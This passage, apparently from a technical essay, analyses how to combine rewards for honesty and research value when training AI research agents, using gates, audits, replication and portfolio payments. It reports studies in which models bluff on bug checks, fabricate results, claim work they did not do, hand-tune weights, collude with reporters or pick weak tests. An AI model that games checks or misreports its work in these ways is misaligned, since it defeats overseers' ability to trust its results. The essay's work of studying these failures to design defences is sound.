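*Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model chooses hypotheses, which the work on confessions and Split Personality Training did not. It used a system called MIRA, in which one model reads a record of the research so far and writes a work order for the next investigation. A fresh agent carries out the order and adds the results to the record. Training changes only the model that writes the work orders, while the agent and the programs that score the work stay fixed.

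The model's reward for each step is the improvement in the best score so far. Agents can see this score while they work. After they submit their final result, a separate "gold" evaluation measures it in a way they never see. The table gives the gold results for models that learned from the visible score. The first three columns show tasks solved out of 100, and the last shows comparisons won against the untrained system.

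| Training of the chooser | Finding equations | Discovering physical laws | Finding causal networks | Improving model designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 8 | 76 | – |
| Chooser and forecaster trained separately | 59 | 8 | 76 | 53 |
| One model trained to choose and to forecast | 60 | 10 | 48 | 58 |

The forecaster predicts how much further the research will improve, which helps to credit choices whose benefits come later. In another version, a single chooser was trained on three of the environments, with causal networks left out. It solved 63 equation tasks and 84 causal networks, although its forecasting had been trained on causal networks.

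The experiment shows that a model can learn to direct research when it is rewarded only for its choices and not for carrying out the work. But people had set every problem, so the model learned how to make progress on a question rather than which question matters. Samanta and colleagues also did not reward honest reporting. A test of the whole scheme would have to train both honest reporting and the choice of problems, and measure whether either gets worse.

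### When one reward changes the other behaviour

The separation can fail most directly when choosing and forecasting share weights. In MIRA, the version that used one model for both did slightly better than the version with separate models on three kinds of task and much worse on causal networks. The two versions also started from different checkpoints, so sharing may not fully explain these differences. When a final pass-or-fail reward replaced the visible score, the shared version did better in two environments and worse in two.

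Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, observed this kind of spillover more directly. They asked models whether short programs contained a bug. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that made the program fail, which a checker could confirm. Or it could answer "correct", which the checker accepted without proof. If the reward is *r* for a confirmed bug and *b* for "correct", and a model's proposed inputs succeed with probability *p*, a simple comparison predicts that honesty will survive on faulty programs when

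p · r / b > 1

One of their models had a *p* of 0.735. If the reward were 1 for a confirmed bug and 0.8 for "correct", that model would get a higher average reward by calling every faulty program correct.

In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, no run above this threshold ended in persistent bluffing, but some runs just above it moved sharply towards bluffing before recovering. Half of the programs were correct, and learning to answer "correct" for those made the model more likely to give the same answer for faulty programs. When they trained a model on faulty programs alone, honesty rose from the start, though they did this only once. A large reward for honesty caused the opposite problem. When *p*·*r* was three times *b*, two models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs and called most of the rest buggy.

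A research agent that learns to write persuasive proposals might similarly start writing persuasive reports. If the reward for admitting flaws is too large, the agent might find flaws in sound experiments. Giving the reporter and the chooser separate weights prevents such spillovers, and using an adapter prevents some of them. In Split Personality Training, training the adapter cannot change the main model, but training the main model can change the reporter, which is the main model with the adapter added. A developer who uses an adapter therefore has to retest, and perhaps retrain, the reporter whenever the chooser changes. Using a frozen earlier copy of the model as the reporter avoids this, but the copy may not be able to interpret what the newer chooser is doing.

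Separate weights do not guarantee sincere honesty either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes models from OpenAI's o3 line that were given different beliefs about what a grader rewarded. A checkpoint from late in training broke its promises in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. An earlier checkpoint was much less sensitive to this belief. A reporter might therefore be accurate only where it expects a check. Developers can respond by making checks hard to predict and by testing the reporter on tasks that appear to reward a good result.

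### Choosers that prefer weak checks

Locking a test stops the chooser from altering it, but the chooser can still pick a hypothesis whose test is easy to pass for the wrong reasons. Suppose a promising idea has a 40% chance of passing a reliable test, and a worthless idea has a 90% chance of passing a benchmark whose answers have leaked onto the internet. If each pass counts as verified and earns 1 point, the promising idea earns 0.4 points on average and the worthless one earns 0.9, so training favours the worthless idea. This can happen even if the reporter describes both experiments accurately.

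One reply, based on the same comparison as in the bug experiment, is that the developer can reduce the reward for passing the weak test until the worthless idea earns less on average, which here means below 0.44 points. This requires an estimate of how often bad ideas pass each test, which the checker can get by submitting ideas known not to work. If the checker cannot estimate the rate, it can refuse the test or require a second, different one.

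The chooser may also ask for a manipulated experiment in its work order, for example by telling the experimenter to train on the test questions. This undermines the evaluation through another agent, without the chooser ever touching it. Locking the plan would only preserve the instruction, so the checker has to review the plan for such requests, and the experimenter should have no access to the evaluation files. Si and colleagues trained only the model that proposes ideas, and the agent that implemented those ideas could not access their validation code for the mathematics problem.

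If checks are so strict that only easily verified results earn a reward, the chooser will avoid slow or uncertain questions, including some of the most important ones. A developer can preserve some of this work by rating proposals for such questions before the evidence arrives, or by letting people assign a share of the questions.

### Reporters that favour choosers

A reporter rewarded for accuracy has no direct incentive to help a chooser. It may gain one if both are copies of the same model and the developer adds their rewards together. Suppose the reporter detects that test data leaked into an experiment and the checker has missed it. If disclosing the leak adds 1 point to the reporter's reward but takes 5 from the chooser's, a model trained on the total gets 4 more points by staying silent. With separate rewards, the reporter gets 1 more point by disclosing the leak.

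This example also shows a limit of the scheme. The chooser's reward should not depend on the content of the report, but an accurate warning about a flawed test should lead to a new test. The checker should therefore investigate the warning and base the chooser's reward only on the findings. A false warning would then delay the reward but not reduce it.

Even with separate rewards, agents that work together repeatedly may also do each other favours. A chooser could send a lenient reporter studies that are easy to describe accurately, and the reporter could in return omit problems that the checker is unlikely to find. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that when an employer cannot measure performance well, banning an activity, such as collusion, can work better than paying people not to do it. A developer can block private messages between agents, assign reporters at random, and remove the chooser's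 identity from the files. Jaffe and Sherburn had separate monitors read what their fixed coder, described earlier, received from the researcher model and what it sent back.

Using models from different companies may help too. In the physics laboratory, an OpenAI model led the research and an Anthropic model ran the experiments. But such models may still share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a measurement neither can control.

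### Good ideas that are badly executed

Separating the chooser from the experimenter makes the chooser's reward depend on someone else's skill. Of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas for improving GRPO, 84% ran successfully when it implemented them itself, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented them. If failed runs get zero reward and successful runs get the same reward in both cases, the chooser's average reward falls by half even though its ideas haven't changed.

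The chooser would then learn to propose whatever that experimenter finds easy. Leaving failed runs out of the reward would avoid this, but the chooser would then not be penalized for proposing ideas that nobody can implement. A better approach is to let several experimenters try an important idea before counting it as a failure. If each had an independent 42% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 89% of the time. In practice their failures will often have a common cause, so the gain will be smaller. The developer can also occasionally give experimenters an idea with a known result. If they cannot reproduce that result, their failures with new ideas are weak evidence about the chooser.

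Some credit also has to wait for later results, because a failed experiment can show what to try next. MIRA therefore counts all the improvement that follows a decision. Suppose the best score is 0.40, an experiment fails, and the next one raises the score to 0.55 because of what the failure revealed. The immediate rewards are 0 and 0.15, but an improvement of 0.15 follows each decision. MIRA then compares this improvement with the forecaster's prediction during training.

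This method gives some credit to a useful failure, but it can also reward a useless experiment that happened to come just before a success. Over many studies, the forecaster can learn to tell the two apart if the record shows which earlier findings the successful work used. If the chooser writes this record, it could exaggerate its own contribution, so the reporter should write it from the logs.

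## Combining the two rewards: gates, audits and replication

Separating the two rewards works best when someone other than the agent verifies every outcome. Verification is expensive, so for most studies a developer has only the agent's own report. The score for a valuable finding then depends on what the agent wrote, which brings back the incentive to exaggerate. The strength of that incentive depends on how the developer combines this score with the score for honesty.

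### Four ways to combine the scores

Let H be an honesty score between 0 and 1, such as the share of checks that a report passes, and let V be the value of the reported finding in points. Four common rules are

weighted sum: R = w·H + V

product: R = H·V

strict gate: R = V if H = 1, otherwise R = 0

honesty first: rank attempts by H, and use V only to break ties

Study B in the earlier example is worth 10 points if the drug works and 1 if it does not. The table compares two honest reports with two false claims that the drug works. The blatant lie fails every honesty check, while the careful lie fails only one of twenty.

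| Report | H | V | Weighted sum, w = 5 | Product | Strict gate | Honesty first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, drug works | 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 1st |
| Honest, drug useless | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2nd |
| Careful lie | 0.95 | 10 | 14.75 | 9.5 | 0 | 3rd |
| Blatant lie | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4th |

Under the weighted sum, both lies earn more than an honest null result. A weight above 9 would deter the blatant lie, but the careful lie loses only 0.05·w, so deterring it takes a weight above 180. Such a large weight can obscure the signal about which study to choose. At a weight of 180, if one of eight attempts gets zero for honesty, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 60. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the 2.8-point difference between studies A and B shrinks to about 0.05 and stays that small until dishonest attempts become rare.

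The product deters the blatant lie, but the careful one still keeps 95% of the bonus. The product deters a lie only if the lie brings H below 0.1. When H can only be 0 or 1, the product and the strict gate are the same rule.

Ranking by honesty first has a longer history in reinforcement learning. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues developed algorithms that maximise one reward and then maximise a second without sacrificing any of the first, and proved that these algorithms converge to the intended behaviour. But *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that this ordering assumes a tiny gain on the first priority outweighs a large gain on the second. A trivial study with an honesty score of 0.99 would rank above a study that found a cure but scored 0.98. Simple studies are easier to report accurately, so the agent would learn to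 choose them. A developer can avoid this by treating all honesty scores above some threshold as equal, which turns the ranking into a gate.

### Sums and gates in training

Experiments in mathematics and programming support combining rewards with gates rather than sums. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive one reward for a correct answer and another for a desirable extra, such as brevity. In their theoretical model, one action always earns the easy reward, and another tries for the hard one but can fail. They proved that if the rule for combining the rewards treats them alike and gives credit for either on its own, the average GRPO update leads to the easy action from any starting point.

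Their experiments showed the same drift. Models rewarded for short answers began to guess, and models rewarded for fast programs wrote programs that exited immediately. Trained on the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards, Qwen3-4B solved 22% of mathematics problems within four attempts. When it was rewarded for brevity only if its answer was correct, it solved 58%, and its responses were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. Lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

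*H²R* (2026) compares three versions of a reward for intermediate steps in mathematics. Accuracy was 45.65% with a strict gate, which gave no reward for a wrong answer, 41.30% with a softer gate, and 39.13% with no gate. The share of wrong answers whose steps still scored highly was 0%, 18.7% and 34.2%, respectively.

A gate does not have to cover the whole reward. The formula in *StructReward* (2026) is

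R = 0.10·format + 0.25·correct + 0.75·correct·steps·(1 + 0.15·consistency)

A wrong answer receives only the 0.10 for format. A developer of research agents could similarly award the design marks in every case and make only the marks for the value of the finding depend on passing the honesty gate.

Gates work less well on graded scores. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tested versions of training in which a length bonus applied only above a quality threshold. These performed worse than multiplying the length and quality rewards, and they produced overly short responses, which the paper attributes to instability from the hard threshold. Gates suit yes-or-no checks, such as whether a number matches the log, but not graded judgments such as an overall impression of honesty.

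In most of these experiments a hard reward, correctness, gated an easier one. A research agent needs the reverse, because honesty has to gate value. Honesty is easiest in simple studies, so the gate penalises studies that are hard to document, but only moderately. If studies like A are worth 0.9 on average and the agent passes the gate in 95% of them, it still earns more from studies like B, worth 3.7, as long as it passes in more than 23% of those.

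### A gate that almost nothing passes

The best example of a strict gate for research comes from the benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers, in fields from quantum computing to materials science. Nine agents attempted every follow-up without a time limit, and each submitted a paper with its code and logs.

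A submission had to meet three conditions, which the agents knew in advance. It had to contain no fabrication or unverifiable claims (integrity), include everything required, such as a plan file written before the evaluation (completeness), and meet the standard of success that the scientist had set. Each condition was a list of questions, and a submission had to pass every question.

None of the 135 submissions met all three criteria, and 114 failed on integrity. In 90, the paper did not match the code, in 85, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68, the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Only one submission was both honest and complete, and it did not meet the scientist's standard.

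If the full gate had been used as a training reward, all 135 submissions would have scored zero, and agents would have learned nothing from 1,943 hours of work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, warns of the same problem. Its gate stopped reward hacking, but only because enough attempts passed it.

A gate on integrity alone would let 21 submissions through. But to learn which studies are more valuable, an agent needs at least two attempts that pass the gate and differ in value. If an agent passes 2% of the time, about 1% of groups of eight attempts would include at least two that pass. Claude Opus 5.5 passed in 4 of 15 cases, and at that rate about two-thirds of groups would. GPT-6 Astra passed in 11 of 15, so almost every group would. An integrity gate is therefore already practical for the strongest agents, but the other two conditions would still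 block nearly all learning.

### What partial credit would pay for

Partial credit would restore the signal. Lee and colleagues also report the average share of questions that each agent passed, which shows how much reward a more lenient scheme would have given. The last column averages the two shares, with a maximum of 1.

| Agent | Passed every integrity question | Passed at least 90% of them | Average share, integrity | Average share, completeness and scientist's standard | Weighted sum |
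|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 98% | 84% | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 90% | 80% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 89% | 75% | 0.82 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 67% | 71% | 0.69 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 54% | 44% | 0.49 |

Fable 5 would receive more than two-thirds of the maximum, although none of its submissions was trustworthy. An agent that claimed to have run an experiment it hadn't might fail one integrity question but pass several more completeness questions if the grader believed the claim. The 90% rule is stricter, but it still allows one false statement for every ten questions, and training would teach the agent to put that statement where it would increase the reward most.

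A better compromise is to keep the integrity gate strict and give partial credit only for completeness and the scientist's standard. Agents that rarely pass the gate could first learn from examples of honest reports or practise on shorter tasks, two of the remedies in *What Broke & Why*. The developer could also let an agent correct its report before the final check, because many wrong numbers in such papers come from mixing up files, and a strict gate would otherwise punish these mistakes as severely as fraud.

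Strict gates also magnify the grader's errors. If an honest report faces 40 questions and the grader is right about each 99% of the time, the report passes only 67% of the time. Lee and colleagues had two models grade 52 submissions four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on single integrity questions, but its four verdicts on the whole integrity gate agreed for only 69% of submissions, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. They chose GPT-6 Astra and counted a question as passed only if three of its four runs agreed. GPT-6 Astra therefore graded its own submissions, which may have raised its scores.

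The graders were better at identifying failures to meet the scientist's goals than at judging scientific worth. When the original scientists criticised a paper for failing to pursue the proposed direction, the automated grades agreed in all 41 cases. The rubrics covered 75% of criticisms of quality and impact, and the grades agreed with 64% of those. This comparison tested only criticisms, so it does not show whether the grader would recognise excellent work. The scientists also chose the questions, so a reward built on these rubrics would teach an agent to carry out valuable studies but not to find them.

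### Weights for process and outcome

How much of a gated reward should depend on the method and how much on the result? Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, varied this balance in logic puzzles about who owns which objects and how people are related. Their reward was

R = λ·P + (1 − λ)·A if the answer is right, otherwise R = 0

where A is 1 for a right answer, P is 1 if every step of the reasoning matches the correct solution, and λ is the weight on the steps. At λ = 0 only the answer counts, and at λ = 1 the reward is the product of the two scores.

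They tried six values of λ, the weight on the steps, with two sets of training puzzles. Rewarding only the answer made the model worse than before training at abductive puzzles, which require inferring a missing event. A weight of 0.2 was enough to reverse the decline. Gains on deductive puzzles, which require following events forward, peaked at a weight of 0.8.

The comparison is biased towards rewards for reasoning, because the final test counted an answer as correct only if the steps matched too. The setup was also very different from research. The model had 107 million parameters, far fewer than current agents, and each puzzle had a known answer and chain of steps. The model could not choose its puzzles or misreport an experiment. Zhu and colleagues trained each version once and did not test a reward without the gate. The result is a reason to test several weights for research agents,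 but not to adopt a weight of 0.8.

### How often to audit

Every rule so far fails if the honesty check misses the lie, since a false report with H = 1 earns the full bonus. A developer can respond with audits, which replicate a random share of claimed discoveries and penalise those that fail. Let B be what an agent gains from a false positive report, q the share of such reports that the developer audits, and d the chance that an audit detects a false one. If the audit catches the lie, the agent loses B and also pays a penalty L. Compared with honesty, a lie earns on average

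(1 − qd)·B − qd·L

Honesty pays at least as well when this is zero or less, which means

qd ≥ B/(B + L)

For study B, a false claim of success gains 9 points. With a penalty of 81, the right-hand side is 0.1. If audits detect 95% of false reports, the developer has to audit about 10.5% of claimed discoveries.

Audits also harm honest agents. Suppose the developer audits 11% of discoveries, and a replication misses a true effect one time in five. An agent that honestly reports a true effect then has a 2.2% chance of failing an audit. If it fails, it loses the 9-point bonus and pays an 81-point penalty, 90 points in total. The average loss per true discovery is therefore about 2 of the 9 points the agent should have earned.

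The loss is larger for effects that are hard to reproduce, perhaps because they are small or depend on exact conditions. An honest discovery loses about 5 points on average if a replication misses the effect half the time, but only 0.5 if it misses one time in twenty. The agent therefore learns to prefer hypotheses whose effects are easier to reproduce, even when the alternatives are equally likely and equally valuable. This preference is partly useful, since fragile effects often have fewer applications, but it also discourages work on fragile effects that are real and important.

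At the lowest audit rate that deters lying, an honest discovery loses B·m/d on average, where m is the chance that a replication misses a true effect. This loss does not depend on the size of the penalty, so only better replications can reduce it, and a larger penalty with fewer audits would not help. If two independent replications both have to fail before the agent loses anything, the loss falls from 1.9 points to 0.4. But a fragile effect may fail twice for the same reason, for instance because the report left out an essential detail.

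Developers can also penalize failed replications less than reports that contradict the logs. A report that contradicts the logs deserves the full penalty, because an honest agent can avoid contradicting them. A failed replication could cancel only the bonus, which would reduce the reward for the honest discovery in the example by just 0.2 points on average. The deterrent would then depend on logs that the agent cannot edit.

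### Why rare audits teach slowly

The audit condition applies to an agent that knows the rule and calculates the average reward. An agent in training learns from the rewards it receives, and when audits are rare, most of its lies succeed. At an audit rate of 11%, a lie about study B loses 0.4 points on average, but the standard deviation for a single lie is 28 points. By the earlier rule of thumb, it would take about 18,000 lies to detect this loss reliably.

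Replicating every claimed discovery with a penalty of 0.9 gives liars and honest agents the same averages as rare audits do. It needs only about 110 lies, and so about 110 replications of false reports, to show the difference between lying and honesty. Rare audits would need about 2,000 such replications. They save money when they discourage people who understand the rule, but in training they may end up costing more.

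Standard GRPO makes matters worse because it divides by the standard deviation, which discards the size of the penalty. If seven attempts honestly report a null result and one lies, the lie receives a weight of +2.65 if undetected and −2.65 if caught, whether the penalty is 1 or 81. On average, training then strengthens lying unless audits catch more than half of all lies. A developer who relies on rare, heavy penalties therefore needs a method without this division, such as Dr. GRPO. Alternatively, the developer can train only on audited attempts, where each lie has a 95% chance of being caught.

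### Replication as a source of verified results

All these schemes depend on replications that are cheap, quick and reliable. Falck and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to automate replication. Their task collection, Replica, contains 310 figures from 100 papers in machine learning and AI for science. Faraday, the replication agent described earlier, has 27 billion parameters and delegates coding to the much larger GPT-5.5.

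Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and on 60% of the 68 tasks from fields it had not trained on. It also avoided some shortcuts. When training stalled on a task to make a network generate a regular signal, Faraday's coding assistant started to set the network's weights by hand, and Faraday stopped it. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the desired signal and selected a saved version that happened to show it.

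Faraday's reward is a weighted sum that averages five scores, only one of which is scientific integrity. An attempt with no integrity and full marks on the other four would earn 0.8, more than the 0.76 for an entirely honest attempt that scored 0.7 on each of the others. The judge inspects the code, though, so it would probably lower a dishonest experiment's other scores too. After training, Faraday beat Claude on reproducing the claim and on the depth of its experiments but only matched it on integrity.

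Replication takes little time by the standards of human research, since each attempt lasts at most an hour and the judge has only another ten minutes. But many of the original experiments were much larger, so Faraday often tests a scaled-down version. One original author thought that "the problem selected is probably too easy". An easy version may confirm a claim that would fail at full scale. Falck and colleagues gave Faraday eight full-scale tasks with up to eight hours and eight processors, and it scored higher than Claude on five. They have not checked the judge against human opinion at that scale.

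Falck and colleagues reduce noise by averaging three judgements of each attempt, and a simpler judge would need eight to be as consistent. But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement was 0.66 between two runs of the judge, 0.30 between two human experts, and 0.19 between the judge and the experts. The ten tasks in this comparison were ones where the two judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher.

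A bigger problem for audits is that Replica rewards an agent for reproducing the published finding. An agent that correctly finds that a claim is false scores lower, because Replica gives marks for matching the original figure and supporting the claim. A replicator trained this way might confirm false reports, which would lower d. Falck and colleagues say they have largely avoided this problem so far because the papers in their collection are well regarded and highly cited, but that a larger collection would need judges that recognise when a result does not replicate. Before using such an agent for audits, a developer should measure both m and d by testing it on findings already known to be true and findings already known to be false.

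Replicating claimed discoveries also doesn't catch null results from tests too weak to find anything. Catching those takes positive controls, which check that an experiment can detect an effect known to exist.

### One study or many, now or later

When a developer rewards each study separately, the agent can tell which choice earned the reward. But separate rewards favour safe choices when only the best result matters, as the earlier comparison of safe ideas and long shots showed. A developer can instead give a single reward for a portfolio of studies. If that reward is based on the best verified result in the portfolio, the agent has a reason to include varied long shots and less reason to avoid failures.

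The disadvantage is that the agent cannot tell which studies helped. Twenty studies like B have a combined value with a standard deviation of about 18, compared with 4.1 for one. If training applies the same total to all twenty choices, the agent needs about twenty times as many rewards to learn that one choice was better than another. An agent could also pad the set with idle studies and rely on one success for the reward. In Faraday's training, the judge also decides how much each step of an attempt contributed. When Falck and colleagues spread the credit evenly in one run, training collapsed after about 50 updates. A judge could similarly divide a portfolio's reward among its studies according to how much each contributed.

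Portfolios can make audits easier to enforce. Twenty honest studies like B earn 74 points on average. If one proven lie cancels the whole amount, the penalty is the agent's own earnings, and the developer has to catch a lie about 11% of the time. But about six of the twenty studies will be true discoveries, and if a failed replication counts as proof of a lie, an honest agent has a 13% chance of losing everything because a replication missed one of them. Cancelling the portfolio only when a report contradicts the logs avoids this risk.

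The developer can also give the reward immediately or later. A quick check may catch only half of false reports, while later work that builds on them might expose 95%. With a penalty of 81, the developer would have to audit 20% of reports with the quick check, but 10.5% if it waited. Waiting also shows which findings other researchers could use, and lets the developer reward the long-term success that Manso emphasised.

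An agent in training cannot wait long for a replication, however, because its weights keep changing. Falck and colleagues used attempts that were at most three to six updates old, in a run of 659 updates. A month-long replication would finish after the agent had become a different model. The developer can therefore reward accurate reporting at once, hold back the bonus for a discovery until a quick replication succeeds, and use slower results to improve the judge that rates later proposals. If the developer replicates every claimed discovery before giving the bonus, a lie about study B earns only 0.45 points on average. A half-point reward for accurate reporting is enough to offset this gain if a failed replication cancels that reward too. An honest discovery still loses 1.8 of its 9 points, about as much as under rare audits.

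### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it teaches about choosing problems | How an agent can game it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | To prefer valuable studies, but also claims that sound valuable | A large bonus pays for a false report | The developer has to retune the weight for each model |
| Product | To prefer valuable studies | Lies that fail only a few checks | Detailed honesty scores |
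| Strict gate | To prefer valuable studies, once several attempts pass | Lies the checks miss; studies that are easy to document | Careful checks, and almost no signal for agents that rarely pass |
| Honesty first | Little, because small differences in honesty decide | Trivial studies that are easy to report | Very precise honesty scores |
| Rare audits with heavy penalties | To prefer valuable effects that replicate easily | Most lies succeed, so training may strengthen them | One replication for every nine claimed discoveries, and very noisy rewards |
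| Replication before every bonus | The same, with much less noise | Claims that a weak replication will confirm | One replication for every claimed discovery |
| Portfolio payment | To combine varied ideas and long shots | Idle studies behind one success | Many studies for each reward, and unclear credit |
| Delayed payment | To prefer findings that prove useful later | Claims that nobody will test before payment | Waiting, while the agent changes |
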